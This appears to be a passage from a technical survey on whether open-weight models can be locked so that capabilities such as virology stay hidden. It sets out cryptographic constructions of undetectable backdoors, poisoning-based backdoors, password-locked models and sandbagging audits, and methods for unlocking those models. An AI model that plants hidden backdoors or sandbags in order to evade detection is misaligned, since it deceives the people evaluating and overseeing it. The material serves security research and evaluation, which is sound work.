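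Cryptographers also treat failed attacks as evidence of security, but they concentrate on a few problems that many schemes share. Decades of work on LWE therefore count in favour of every scheme with a valid reduction to it, while each new masking scheme starts with almost no such record. Yang and colleagues recommend that designers provide a proof and also invite attacks before release, because a developer can't switch to a better scheme once people have downloaded the weights.

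### Protecting ownership is not withholding a capability

Even a perfect mask on the weights of a phone's model wouldn't stop the phone's owner from asking the model about viruses. A company might still consider the mask a complete success, because competitors couldn't copy the model.

The two goals also differ when an attacker trains a replacement. A company's property is still safe if a competitor spends its own money and data to build an equally good model, but a lock on virology knowledge has failed if someone uses their own money and data to train the unlocked part of the model and restore that knowledge.

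El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, set out to withhold capabilities. Their models are unlocked with a key that specifies how to rearrange about 5% of the weights, rather than with a password in the prompt, as in password-locked models. The researchers train the model from scratch to work in both arrangements, then teach the private capability only to the rearranged version.

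The models had 180 million and 650 million weights. In one test, the smaller model memorised 400 invented biographies and recalled all of them with the key and none without it. Fine-tuning the public version on half of the biographies didn't reveal any of the others, and an attacker who knew 90% of the key still got almost nothing.

Invented biographies are an easy case for the defender, though, because you can't work out one person's salary from another's. Virology is harder to protect because someone who learns part of it can often work out more, and an attacker can train the model on textbooks. El Feghali and colleagues also state that they have no cryptographic proof and that their tests don't cover attackers who adapt to the design.

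They chose rearrangement partly because the key is small, about 13 kilobytes for the larger model. An ordinary add-on of comparable quality would take up about 11 megabytes, and they object that developers would have to distribute it securely. But a developer who publishes the add-on in encrypted form has to distribute only a 16-byte key securely.

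## Can a network hide a function from someone who reads every weight?

An encrypted add-on stays outside the working network until someone unlocks it. A more ambitious lock would put the restricted function into the same weights the network uses to answer ordinary questions, and make those weights look like the result of normal training. Someone who had the weights would then see no sign of a hidden function.

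Cryptographers have proved that some networks can hide very simple functions from someone who reads every weight. They study this as a threat, in which an attacker hides a backdoor and an honest user tries to find it. With a lock, the developer hides the function and the attacker searches for it.

### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser and colleagues gave the first precise definitions of hidden backdoors in 2022. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier, a network that reads a loan application and outputs 1 (approve) or −1 (reject). The bank can check its accuracy on past applications. But a dishonest company could build in a backdoor that lets any application be approved after changes to a few details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, and sell those changes to applicants.

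Formally, a backdoor consists of two algorithms:

- **Backdoor** trains a classifier and also produces a secret key.
- **Activate** takes the key and any input *x*, and returns a very similar input *x*′ that gets the opposite output.

The definition compares Backdoor with Train, the honest algorithm the customer asked for. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient adversary can tell, with more than a negligible advantage, which of the two produced a given classifier. It is black-box undetectable if this holds for adversaries who can only submit inputs, and white-box undetectable if it holds even for those who read every weight.

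An undetectable backdoor can't noticeably reduce accuracy, because the adversary could then measure the accuracy and tell the two apart.

Goldwasser and colleagues also define a separate property, non-replicability. A backdoor is non-replicable if seeing many inputs paired with their altered versions doesn't help someone make another altered input. The definition compares people who have seen such pairs with people who haven't, because ordinary classifiers often have adversarial examples (inputs changed slightly so that the network misclassifies them), which anyone may be able to find without a key.

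### A signature inside the input

The simplest construction works for any network and uses a digital signature scheme, in which a secret signing key produces signatures that anyone can check with a public verification key. Without the signing key, an efficient adversary has only a negligible chance of producing a valid signature, even after seeing many others.

The backdoored network treats part of every input as a possible signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the network produces the output specified in the input. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. To activate the backdoor, the key holder writes a valid signature into unimportant parts of the input, such as the last digits of some numbers. With a 2,048-bit signature, this changes at most 2,049 bits, including one that specifies the desired output.

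Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this backdoor is black-box undetectable and non-replicable, assuming only that one-way functions exist. Even someone who reads all the weights can't find an input on which the network differs from the original, because finding one would require forging a signature.

This would be convenient for a lock because the developer could approve requests one at a time without giving anyone the signing key, as in OML. But the construction does not disguise the signature check, so someone who has the weights can find and disable it.

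### A backdoor in the random numbers

To hide a backdoor from someone who reads the weights, Goldwasser and colleagues used networks in which some weights are supposed to be random. One example is random Fourier features, a 2007 method for training networks with a single hidden layer. The trainer draws the hidden layer's weights at random and trains only the output layer.

Each unit in the hidden layer computes cos(2π(⟨*g*, *x*⟩ + *b*)). Here *x* is the input, *g* is a list of random numbers from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), and *b* is a random shift. ⟨*g*, *x*⟩ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The classifier's output is the sign of a weighted sum of these cosines.

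A dishonest trainer follows the same procedure, except that they choose a secret list of numbers *s* and draw each *g* so that ⟨*g*, *s*⟩ is almost exactly a whole number plus one half. Adding *s* to any input then shifts every cosine by half a period, which reverses its sign.

For example, suppose that ⟨*g*, *x*⟩ + *b* is 0.1 and ⟨*g*, *s*⟩ is 3.5. Without the key, the unit computes cos(2π × 0.1), which is about 0.81. With the key, it computes cos(2π × 3.6), which is about −0.81. The same thing happens in every unit, so the whole sum changes sign and the classifier gives the opposite answer. (This could fail if the sum was extremely close to zero, so the proof assumes that it isn't.)

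To detect the backdoor, a reader would have to tell the altered lists *g* from ordinary Gaussian ones. If we plot ordinary lists as points in space, they form a round cloud. The altered ones lie in thin parallel layers, so cryptographers call them Gaussian pancakes. The layers are obvious from the side, but the cloud looks round from almost any other direction, and nobody knows an efficient way to find the right direction when there are hundreds of dimensions.

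The proof relies on a problem called continuous LWE. The solver receives many pairs, each with a list *y* of Gaussian random numbers and a number *z* between 0 and 1. They must decide whether *z* is random or is the fractional part of γ⟨*y*, *w*⟩ + *e*, where *w* is a secret direction, γ is a fixed scale and *e* is a small random error. Anyone who could detect the backdoor could also solve this problem, which would give a quantum algorithm for finding approximately short vectors in arbitrary lattices. Most cryptographers believe this can't be done efficiently. The November 2026 attacks on structured lattices don't undermine the proof, because it doesn't depend on lattices having any special structure.

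Because only the random draw is different, the usual checks on a supplier don't reveal the backdoor. The company could honestly prove that it ran the right algorithm on the right data. The customer would also have to supply the random numbers or verify where they came from. The backdoor also works with training methods designed to prevent adversarial examples, producing a network in which every input has an adversarial example but which nobody can efficiently tell from a robust one.

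However, this backdoor is easy to replicate. The altered input is *x* + *s*, so anyone who sees both it and *x* can subtract *x* to get the key, *s*.

Goldwasser and colleagues also outline a version for random networks made of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The trainer draws the hidden weights with slightly more variation along a secret direction that involves only a few of the input's coordinates. Adding a multiple of this direction to an input raises the hidden layer's output enough to change the answer.

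Detecting this version means solving sparse PCA, the problem of deciding whether a collection of random lists varies more than it should along some unknown direction of this kind. Researchers believe this is hard because it is linked to planted clique, the problem of detecting whether someone has added a group of people who all know each other to a large random network of acquaintances. The guarantee is weaker than for the Fourier version. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that the detector's advantage shrinks towards zero as the neural network grows, but is not negligible in the cryptographic sense.

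### Any network, if honest developers obfuscate

Both constructions need a layer of untrained random weights, which most networks don't have. Kalavasis and colleagues cover all kinds of networks by changing what counts as an honestly produced model. They assume that honest companies convert their trained networks to circuits and apply indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) before release, to protect trade secrets and private training data.

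If iO and one-way functions exist, a dishonest company can add a backdoor to any network it releases in this way. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that the backdoor is white-box undetectable and non-replicable, a combination that neither of the 2022 constructions achieved.

Obfuscating a network with a signature backdoor isn't enough to hide the backdoor. Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) makes two programs indistinguishable only if they agree on every input, and the backdoored network disagrees with the original on some inputs that contain a valid signature.

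The proof for the keyed lock suggests a way around this. If the backdoor checks for a key the way that lock does, nobody without the key can tell the network from one whose backdoor no key can open. That second network gives the same output as a clean one on every input, so iO applies. The attacker can make the backdoor non-replicable by also requiring a signature.

Kalavasis and colleagues extend their method to language models. Text has no unimportant last digits that could hold a key, so they assume there is a steganographic function that can hide the key in the wording of a prompt.

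In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (July 2026), Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa object that even the honest networks in this result must contain obfuscated circuits. A real customer wouldn't expect to find an enormous unreadable circuit in a network, and might refuse to use a network that had one even if they couldn't prove anything was wrong.

This objection matters less for a lock, because a developer who announces that a model is locked can also announce that it is obfuscated. Current iO schemes are far too slow to run a model, which is a bigger obstacle for the developer.

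### Hiding from a detector with unlimited time

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa also describe a backdoor for deep networks that needs no obfuscation. They place three constraints on the network:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix of random Gaussian numbers, which training never changes. This turns *n* input numbers into a smaller number *m*.
- The remaining layers can be trained freely, as long as they are bi-Lipschitz. This means that the distance between any two outputs stays within fixed multiples of the distance between the two signals that entered those layers.
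- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel brightnesses from 0 to 255.

This backdoor lets the key holder produce collisions (pairs of different inputs with almost identical outputs) rather than reverse the network's answer. The key is a list *z* of *n* numbers, each +1 or −1, that the first layer's matrix *A* maps to nearly zero. Because *A*(*x* + *z*) = *Ax* + *Az*, adding *z* to any input barely changes the first layer's output. A key holder might use this to make an altered photograph match the original in a recognition system.

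When *n* is much larger than *m*, almost every random matrix *A* has a few lists *z* for which *Az* is extremely small, because there are 2^*n* lists to choose from. But finding one from the matrix alone is hard under standard assumptions about lattices. The trainer avoids the search by choosing *z* first and then drawing a random matrix for which *Az* is tiny.

This slightly changes the distribution of matrices, because a matrix with twice as many suitable lists becomes twice as likely to come up. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the number of suitable lists varies very little between matrices, so the total variation distance between honest and backdoored networks is about √(*m*/*n*), ignoring a logarithmic factor. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two procedures give to the same event, so it limits how well any detector can tell the networks apart,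 even with unlimited computing time.

A backdoor's strength measures how useful it is, as the ratio between the closest collision that an efficient adversary can find without the key and the collisions that the key provides. A strength of one or less gives the backdoor's owner no advantage. Here the strength grows as 2^(*n*/*m*), divided by √(*nm*) and by a factor for how unevenly the later layers stretch distances.

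For example, suppose the first layer turns 10,000 numbers into 100, and the later layers cause little distortion. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the total variation distance is about 0.1, so even the best detector would be right about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The key holder's collisions would be about 10^27 times closer than anyone else's.

An advantage of 0.1 is far from negligible, and a detector can get close to it by simply squaring all the numbers in the matrix and adding them up. In the example, the total averages 1,000,000 for an honest matrix and about 999,900 for a backdoored one. Chance variation in either total is around 1,400, so a single matrix reveals almost nothing, but someone with a few thousand networks from the same trainer could probably tell that the trainer was planting backdoors. By contrast, no efficient detector gains more than a negligible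 advantage against the Fourier backdoor, though one with unlimited time could find it.

However, Bogdanov and colleagues report that the 2022 Fourier backdoor has a strength below one, which means that someone without the key can efficiently find better adversarial examples than the key provides. They credit this observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. The backdoor is undetectable, but it doesn't give its owner any power that other people lack.

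Their own experiments are small. They trained a network on 784-pixel pictures of clothing, whose first layer turned each picture into 256 numbers. A simple classifier that used the network's outputs was about 89% accurate, compared with at most 84% for linear models. They used the key to alter a picture of an ankle boot so that the network's output for the altered picture was closer to its output for the original than its output for a different ankle boot was. But at this size √(*m*/*n*) is 0.57 and 2^(*n*/*m*) is only about 8, so the theorem guarantees very little about secrecy or strength.

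In another test, on single matrices with 100 input numbers, the planted list gave results 200 to 400 million times smaller than the best that three other methods found. This backdoor is stronger than the theorem allows at this size, and a detector with unlimited time could notice it. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that no efficient detector could, but they haven't proved it.

### Do these backdoors work in practice?

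*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) built the Fourier backdoor with ordinary scientific software. In the main test, each input had 64 numbers and the hidden layer had 1,200 units. The backdoored network was 68.8% accurate, and a clean one was 68.4% accurate. The key reversed 86.9% of predictions at first, and at least 99.8% after the researchers corrected one parameter.

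Collins and colleagues also ran six statistical tests, three on the weights and three on the network's behaviour, and none found a significant difference from a clean network. This shows that the construction works as described, but passing six tests is much weaker than resisting every efficient detector. The largest inputs they tried had only 128 numbers, and they warn that their results don't show that these sizes are cryptographically meaningful.

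One of the control tests also helps explain why having the real key gives so little advantage. A randomly chosen fake key reversed 48.9% of predictions, so someone without the real key could probably reverse any particular prediction within a few tries.

Two papers from May 2026 apply the sparse PCA idea to trained image classifiers. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) add a faint signal to a network's last layers and cover it with random noise. A trained network's weights don't follow any known random distribution, so there is no obvious clean version to compare the backdoored network with. They therefore compare it with the original network with only the noise added, and prove that telling the two networks apart is at least as hard as sparse PCA.

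The experiments covered three network designs and three sets of images. The table shows results for two of the designs. Success is the share of altered images that the network put in the category the attacker wanted.

| Images | Network | Accuracy with noise only | Accuracy with backdoor | Success of backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects and animals | ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% |
| Objects and animals | Vision Transformer | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% |
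| House numbers | ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| House numbers | Vision Transformer | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Traffic signs | ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% |
| Traffic signs | Vision Transformer | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% |

Three published detection tools did only slightly better than guessing. The shares of backdoored and noise-only networks that a tool flagged differed by an average of 12 percentage points.

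But measuring a network's accuracy is a simpler way to detect many of these backdoors. The noise alone barely lowered accuracy, while the backdoor lowered ResNet-18's by 7 to 9 percentage points on average, so anyone who knows how accurate the network should be would have reason to be suspicious. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which describes networks as their layers become very wide, but the guarantee clearly doesn't hold for these networks at their actual size. The Vision Transformer lost less than 1.5 points, so this test would be less reliable there.

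Eggen and colleagues object to the comparison because ordinary training doesn't produce a trained network with noise added to it. The same objection applies to the work of Kalavasis and colleagues. In both cases, the proof shows that a backdoored network looks like a kind of clean network that a developer wouldn't normally release.

Any network that can tell two categories apart must already represent the difference between them. Eggen and colleagues create a backdoor by strengthening that representation, without adding anything foreign to the network. They report consistently high success and a negligible loss of accuracy on a ResNet and a Vision Transformer. However, they only conjecture that the backdoor is undetectable, and they assume that the detector has no clean copy of the network for comparison.

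### What this means for a lock

These results show that, under standard assumptions, some networks can contain a hidden function that even a patient reader with a powerful computer can't detect. So we can't conclude that every lock will fail just because someone who has the weights can keep searching them.

But the functions hidden this way so far are tiny. In the Fourier network, the hidden function is the original output with its sign reversed, which anyone who sees the output can compute. A collision hides even less, since it only makes two inputs look alike. Neither gives the key holder any knowledge that other users couldn't already get from the network.

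A virology expert would need a lot of extra knowledge, stored in a form the network could use. In the example with 10,000 input numbers, the whole secret is 10,000 bits, or 1,250 bytes. An add-on of 200 megabytes would be 160,000 times larger.

A developer could hide more by replacing a layer's random numbers with an encrypted file, because well-encrypted data looks random. But the network couldn't run the file while it was encrypted. The key holder would have to extract it, decrypt it and use it separately, so it would be an ordinary encrypted add-on stored in a less obvious place.

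### Undetectable does not mean inaccessible

White-box undetectability protects a hidden capability to some extent. As with the encrypted add-on, an attacker without the key gains no real advantage from having the locked model rather than a clean one that knows no virology, if nobody can efficiently tell the two apart.

But the attacker may still be able to fine-tune either model to expert level in virology, even while the lock remains undetectable. The Fourier backdoor is an extreme case, because an adversary can reverse a clean network's answers about as easily as a backdoored one's.

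A lock can be secure even if attackers can detect it. For example, everyone can see that an encrypted add-on exists, but they can't read it without the key. Hiding the lock would help only if attackers wouldn't otherwise think to look for one, and a developer who offers keys to vetted laboratories can hardly keep its existence secret.

Since detecting backdoors may be impossible, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest neutralising them without finding them. For example, a user can run the network on several slightly randomised copies of each input and average the results, which cancels out small malicious changes. Such defences help a bank that wants to be rid of a hidden function, but they don't unlock hidden virology expertise for someone who wants to use it.

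### How far are these networks from a language model?

The Fourier and ReLU constructions apply to networks with one hidden layer, and Bogdanov and colleagues need a first layer that stays random. Developers normally train every layer of a language model, including the first. Training starts from random weights, but Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their white-box backdoors could survive it.

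The bi-Lipschitz condition is also hard to meet. It rules out any later layer that compresses its input, because compression makes some different inputs look the same. A classifier that sorts pictures into ten categories would probably violate the condition in its final layers, so Bogdanov and colleagues instead tested a network that outputs a long numerical description of each picture.

The methods for trained classifiers come closer to real systems, and the Vision Transformer has much in common with a language model. But these methods only make the network assign images to a category it already has. Of these constructions, only the one by Kalavasis and colleagues extends to language models and could hide an arbitrary program, and it depends on iO.

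## Can training install such a lock, or must it be written into the weights?

Every hidden function with a security proof was either written directly into the program or inserted by choosing the network's random numbers dishonestly. Developers usually change a model's behaviour by training it on examples, and they could try to install a lock the same way. They would add a password to half of a set of virology prompts, then train the model to answer those prompts well and the others badly.

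In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Masahiro Kaneko proves that training can't produce a condition that is easy to install but hard for others to learn. The paper is about attackers who plant backdoors by poisoning training data, but its argument also applies to a developer who trains a lock into a model.

### Installing a condition means learning it

Kaneko describes the condition as a function *V* that returns 1 on inputs that trigger the hidden behaviour and 0 on all others. The installer labels some example inputs using *V* and trains the model on them. *V* may influence training only through these labels, so the network's design, starting weights and random numbers must not depend on it. The example inputs must also come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor will later operate.

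If the training works, the model shows the hidden behaviour on almost all new triggers and on almost no other inputs. Anyone with the model can then predict *V* by submitting an input and checking whether the behaviour appears. Training followed by this check is therefore a learning algorithm for *V*, because it turns labelled examples of *V* into a program that predicts *V* on new inputs.

The predictor makes exactly the same mistakes as the backdoor. If the model misses 4% of triggers and wrongly reacts to 2% of other inputs, and half of all inputs are triggers, the predictor is wrong 3% of the time. This observation is the whole proof of Kaneko's lemma, apart from checking that the training and the test both run in polynomial time. It has two consequences:

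- If training on labelled examples can install *V*, anyone with as many labelled examples as the installer used can repeat the training and get their own copy of *V*.
- If no efficient algorithm can learn *V*, no efficient training procedure can install it from labelled examples.

Suppose a developer wants every question to carry its own code, which a pseudorandom function computes from the question and a secret key. The developer trains the model on many questions, half with correct codes and half with random ones. If the model could then recognise correct codes on new questions, training would be an efficient way to tell the function's outputs from random strings. By definition, no efficient algorithm can do that without the key. The model might memorise the codes in its training data, but it could not check new ones.

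Kaneko also considers hiding a secret key in the model. If the key is in the prompt or system instructions, anyone who holds the weights can read it. If it is in the weights, it can only have got there through the labels, so the lemma still applies. The theorem does not apply to the signature and Fourier backdoors because they use other routes. Kaneko also cites work that compiles cryptographic functions directly into a transformer's weights.

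### Where would the labelled examples come from?

The theorem assumes that the person reconstructing *V* has a supply of labelled examples, including triggers, and knows the training procedure. It also assumes that the model checks the condition itself, without querying an outside server. A more general version adds assumptions about how flexible the learner is and how fast it runs, but someone who repeats the installer's training doesn't need those.

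The assumption that labelled examples are available is the hardest to meet. Kaneko acknowledges that having the weights does not by itself provide representative triggers, and that an installer can make triggers rare or hard to find.

With a single fixed password, the assumption of labelled triggers already reveals the secret, because every trigger contains the password. Reconstruction is a more interesting problem when a condition has many triggers, such as a writing style or a different code for each question. Even then, a copy of *V* only recognises triggers and may not help anyone produce them, as with digital signatures.

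So the theorem's first consequence has little bearing on a simple password lock. The second is more useful to a developer because it rules out using training to install a check that is cryptographically hard to learn.

### Tests on four language models

Kaneko tested both consequences on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Each input was a list of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. The installer multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results and took the remainder after dividing by 1,024. The input was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512.

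In the easy version, the weight at one secret position was 1 and the others were 0, so the condition depended only on the number at that position. In the hard version, all 16 weights were random. Recovering them is an instance of learning with rounding, a close relative of learning with errors (LWE) that uses rounding instead of random errors.

A shorter list shows why the hard version is difficult. With secret weights 5, 9 and 2, the list 700, 20, 300 gives 4,280, which leaves a remainder of 184, so the list is not a trigger. Changing the 20 to 60 gives 4,640, which leaves 544, so the new list is a trigger. A small change to any number can reverse the answer, so knowing the answers for similar lists is of little help.

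The installer trained each model to produce a fixed phrase in response to triggers. A second person, the reconstructor, received the same number of labelled examples and trained a fresh copy of the same base model to classify inputs as triggers or non-triggers. The table shows the range of accuracy across the four models, where 50% is chance.

| Triggers in training | One position: installer | One position: reconstructor | All 16 weights: installer | All 16 weights: reconstructor |
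|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49–52% | 48–54% | 49–51% | 49–51% |
| 100 | 53–62% | 51–59% | 48–51% | 49–51% |
| 1,000 | 68–83% | 67–79% | 49–52% | 50–52% |
| 10,000 | 86–94% | 85–93% | 50–51% | 48–51% |

In the easy version, both improved together. In the hard version, neither learned anything that worked on new inputs. The installer's models classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly, but only by memorising them. The problem uses only 16 numbers, far too few for real cryptography, so the experiment shows that ordinary fine-tuning fails on it, not that every method would.

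Another experiment measured how many examples each side needed to reduce its error to 5%. Here the trigger was a prompt containing all of *k* secret strings, with *k* from 1 to 10. The researcher tried six sample sizes from 30 to 10,000, and the sizes the two sides typically needed were never more than one step apart.

Kaneko then replaced the reconstructor's correct labels with labels taken from the backdoored model's own reactions, using an existing tool to search the model for likely triggers. This worked as well as correct labels for one or two strings, but needed roughly one step more data for three to eight. With ten strings, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples. The search also relied on knowing the exact phrase the backdoor produces. Someone attacking a virology lock wouldn't know the locked answers word for word, so the search might be harder.

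### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

Kaneko's installer doesn't choose the final function, because training does. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied an attacker who can write the function directly. Their defender doesn't have to search for the trigger, but must recognise it when it arrives. They define a game with four steps:

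1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function *f* from a known class. Its output is always 0 or 1.
2. A random draw from that distribution determines the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses another function *f*\* from the same class. It must give a different output from *f* on the trigger, but may differ from *f* on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, and has to say which.

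The attacker must commit to *f* before learning the trigger, because otherwise the game could be hopeless for the defender even with very simple functions. Suppose every function in the class returns 1 on a single input and 0 elsewhere. An attacker who knew the trigger could make *f* return 1 there and make *f*\* return 1 at another random point. Whether given *f* or *f*\*, the defender would almost always see a function that returns 1 at one random point, and an unrelated input on which the function returns 0.

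If the defender has unlimited computing time, the result depends on the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of outputs. For example, rules of the form "return 1 if the number is at least *t*" have VC dimension 1, because no such rule returns 1 on a smaller number and 0 on a larger one.

Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender facing a class of VC dimension *d* can win with probability about 1 − *d*ε, ignoring constants, and never less than 1/2. If *d* is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, the defender loses about one game in a thousand.

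To check whether the attacker changed the function's output on a suspicious input, the defender predicts that output from its outputs on a random sample of other inputs. The sample is small enough that it will probably miss the inputs where the attacker changed the output, so the prediction reflects *f*. The defender repeats this many times and raises the alarm if most predictions disagree with the actual output. The method fails when ε is larger than about 1/*d*, because the attacker can then take *d* inputs on which every pattern of outputs is possible and change the output on just one of them. The outputs on the others don't help predict it.

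The general prediction method takes exponential time. But when a class is efficiently learnable, the defender can make the predictions with the learning algorithm, so the class is also efficiently defendable. Christiano and colleagues show that the reverse is not true by using an idealised random function to construct a class that is easy to defend but hard to learn.

Decision trees are a more natural example of defence being faster than learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input and gives an output at the end of each branch. A uniformly random input has a one in 2^30 chance of reaching the end of a particular branch 30 tests long, so in a tree with 1,000 branches it has less than a one in a million chance of going through 30 or more tests. A backdoor that changes the output on very few inputs needs a long branch, so the defender can count the tests an input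 goes through and be suspicious if there are many.

### Functions that defeat every efficient defender

If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exist, the defender can't do noticeably better than a coin flip for Boolean circuits of polynomial size. In the proof, *f* is an obfuscated pseudorandom function that returns one bit. To build *f*\*, the attacker needs a "punctured" key, which computes the function everywhere except at the trigger and leaves the missing bit looking random. The attacker then adds the wrong bit for the trigger and obfuscates the result.

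The argument that the defender can't notice uses a third program, which has the punctured key but contains the correct bit for the trigger. This program computes the same function as *f*, so iO makes the two indistinguishable. Replacing the correct bit with the wrong one gives *f*\*. Nobody with only the punctured key can tell which bit is correct, so the defender can't notice that change either.

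This game differs slightly from a lock designer's problem. Someone who holds the weights can already test a candidate password by typing it in, so a lock isn't insecure just because its class is easy to defend. The impossibility result is more relevant to locks, because it shows that obfuscated code can treat an input specially without revealing this even to someone who has both the code and the input. But the construction hides only one changed bit, and the developer has to write the obfuscated function directly. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce it, although a trained network could be hard to read in a looser sense.

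### Password-locked models

Locks made by fine-tuning are much simpler. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built them in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* to study whether safety tests could miss abilities that a model has but doesn't show. They trained a capable model to answer as well as it could when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise.

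The password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed at both ends of the prompt. Of the training prompts without it, 80% contained a wrong password and 20% contained none. The wrong passwords included chess moves, random strings and remarks about swordfish. The locked models had about 7 billion weights, and the tasks included programming, mathematics, finding mistakes in code and multiple-choice questions.

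The researchers then tried to restore the locked ability without the password. For tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good example was often enough to recover most of it. The multiple-choice test needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because the model learns less from a one-letter answer. At finding mistakes in code, the model trained on reference answers never did quite as well as it did with the password.

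Even when each subject had its own password, training the model on correct answers in one locked subject usually unlocked the others too. A developer who locked virology and chemistry with different passwords might therefore find that training on correct chemistry answers also unlocks virology.

An attacker doesn't always need good examples. Greenblatt and colleagues also let the model attempt problems and rewarded correct solutions. This recovered most of the model's ability at programming and finding mistakes, as long as the locked model sometimes succeeded by chance. It worked less well on mathematics, where the weak model being imitated almost never found a correct solution to reward. An attacker who has no expert answers and can't recognise good ones would face a similar problem.

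Fine-tuning tends to make shallow changes, so the researchers also trained small models, with 18 million weights, that had the lock from the start. These models learned to apply sequences of simple functions to numbers. Unlocking them took two to four times as much data as unlocking models that acquired the lock later, but the amount was still small.

Greenblatt and colleagues were testing ways to uncover hidden abilities and didn't try to make their locks resist fine-tuning, so these results don't show how strong a trained lock can be.

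### Later attempts to open the locks

Training on a single correct answer to the locked task also fully restored every password-locked model in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), which used much larger models. (Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test.) One team prepared five models with 70 billion weights each, some of them locked, and another team tried to identify the locked ones. The second team classified only one model correctly in the first round and two in the second, even though it could also train the models in the second round.

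The lock was therefore hard to detect but easy to open. The training example had to come from a task on which the lock impaired the model's performance. Taylor and colleagues warn that password locks may be easier to open than other forms of sandbagging.

Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, studied how the locks work inside eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. They recorded the numbers each network computed internally with and without the password, and found a direction along which the two cases differed.

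In one model, the position along this direction was −28 without the password and +68 with it. When the researchers moved it gradually from one value to the other, accuracy stayed low until about 60% of the way and then rose sharply. The password was working like a switch. Setting the switch by hand in a few layers recovered 94% to 101% of the lost accuracy across the eleven models, compared with 90% to 103% for fine-tuning. (Values above 100% mean that the model did slightly better than with the password.)

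The switch also depended little on the subject of the questions. Le and colleagues located it using school science questions, then used it to unlock answers about hazardous biology. However, they needed a few examples of the model running with the password, and without any they recovered only about 28%.

*Activation Flow* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) removed most of that limitation. The researchers used 40 questions with correct answers to calculate a single list of numbers to add inside the network. They tested this on six models, three locked by training with a password and three by written instructions to answer wrongly. Average accuracy on new four-choice questions rose from 5% to 85%, compared with 88% after fine-tuning and 92% for the unlocked models. For one model with 7 billion weights, the list had 3,584 numbers, whereas fine-tuning adjusted about 10 million. They note that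 the same edit could remove a lock a developer added on purpose, but that anyone able to make the edit could already fine-tune the model.

Some trained locks are harder to open. Le and colleagues also tested a model with circuit-breaking, extra training that disrupts the network's internal representations when the password is missing. Fine-tuning and the other methods they tried recovered at most 19% of the lost accuracy. The model still had the capability, since it performed almost normally with the password, and removing the component added by the extra training restored the ordinary lock. These tests don't rule out stronger attacks, and Le and colleagues note that other researchers have broken circuit-breaking when it protects a model's refusals.

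Fine-tuning can also be improved as a way of opening other locks. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) chose which parts of a network to target based on how the parts vary together. This improved existing methods of restoring hidden abilities, including methods that change the weights (*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*).

### Why a longer password doesn't help

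The attacks in these studies bypassed the password instead of guessing it. The model must check for the password, and the result determines whether it answers well. However long the password is, an attacker can set that result directly or train the model to answer well without the password.

A password-locked model's weights contain the skill in usable form, unlike the weights in an encrypted add-on. The password only determines when the model uses the skill.

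Training doesn't guarantee that the password stays secret either, because nothing in ordinary training scrambles it the way a one-way function does. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, analysed the weights of two small language models without running them or knowing whether they had backdoors. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, the method's top-ranked token from the whole vocabulary was part of the trigger phrase. Finding one token falls short of recovering a long random password, but it shows that training can leave visible traces of the trigger.

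A developer could protect the password by writing a cryptographic check into the weights by hand and connecting it to the trained skill. Kaneko's theorem wouldn't apply, since the check wouldn't be learned from labelled examples. But if the skill remained in readable weights, an attacker could still bypass the check.

For the same reason, Kaneko's theorem covers only part of a lock designer's problem. It concerns only reconstructing the condition, which an attacker who wants virology answers may not need to do if another string also unlocks them. In *ToxScreen* (2026), a set of tests for recovering triggers from open-weight models, three methods that searched for effective prompts never found the planted trigger, but they did find other strings that got past the model's safeguards.

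## Does a hidden or protected function survive when the weights are changed?

Hiding a function in a network and making it survive changes to the network are separate problems. Suppose a dishonest company sells a bank an obfuscated loan classifier that contains a signature backdoor. The bank can't find the backdoor by reading the code, but it can still remove or disable it. It can replace the classifier with one it trains itself, or wrap the original in a small program that rounds every loan amount to the nearest hundred dollars, which destroys a signature hidden in the last digits. If the bank can still adjust the weights, it can also overwrite them through further training.

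Goldwasser and colleagues suggested in 2022 that obfuscation might make a backdoor harder to remove without breaking the classifier, but they didn't prove it. They did prove that a function can survive one common way of changing weights, even when nothing in the network is hidden.

### A network that gradient descent can't change

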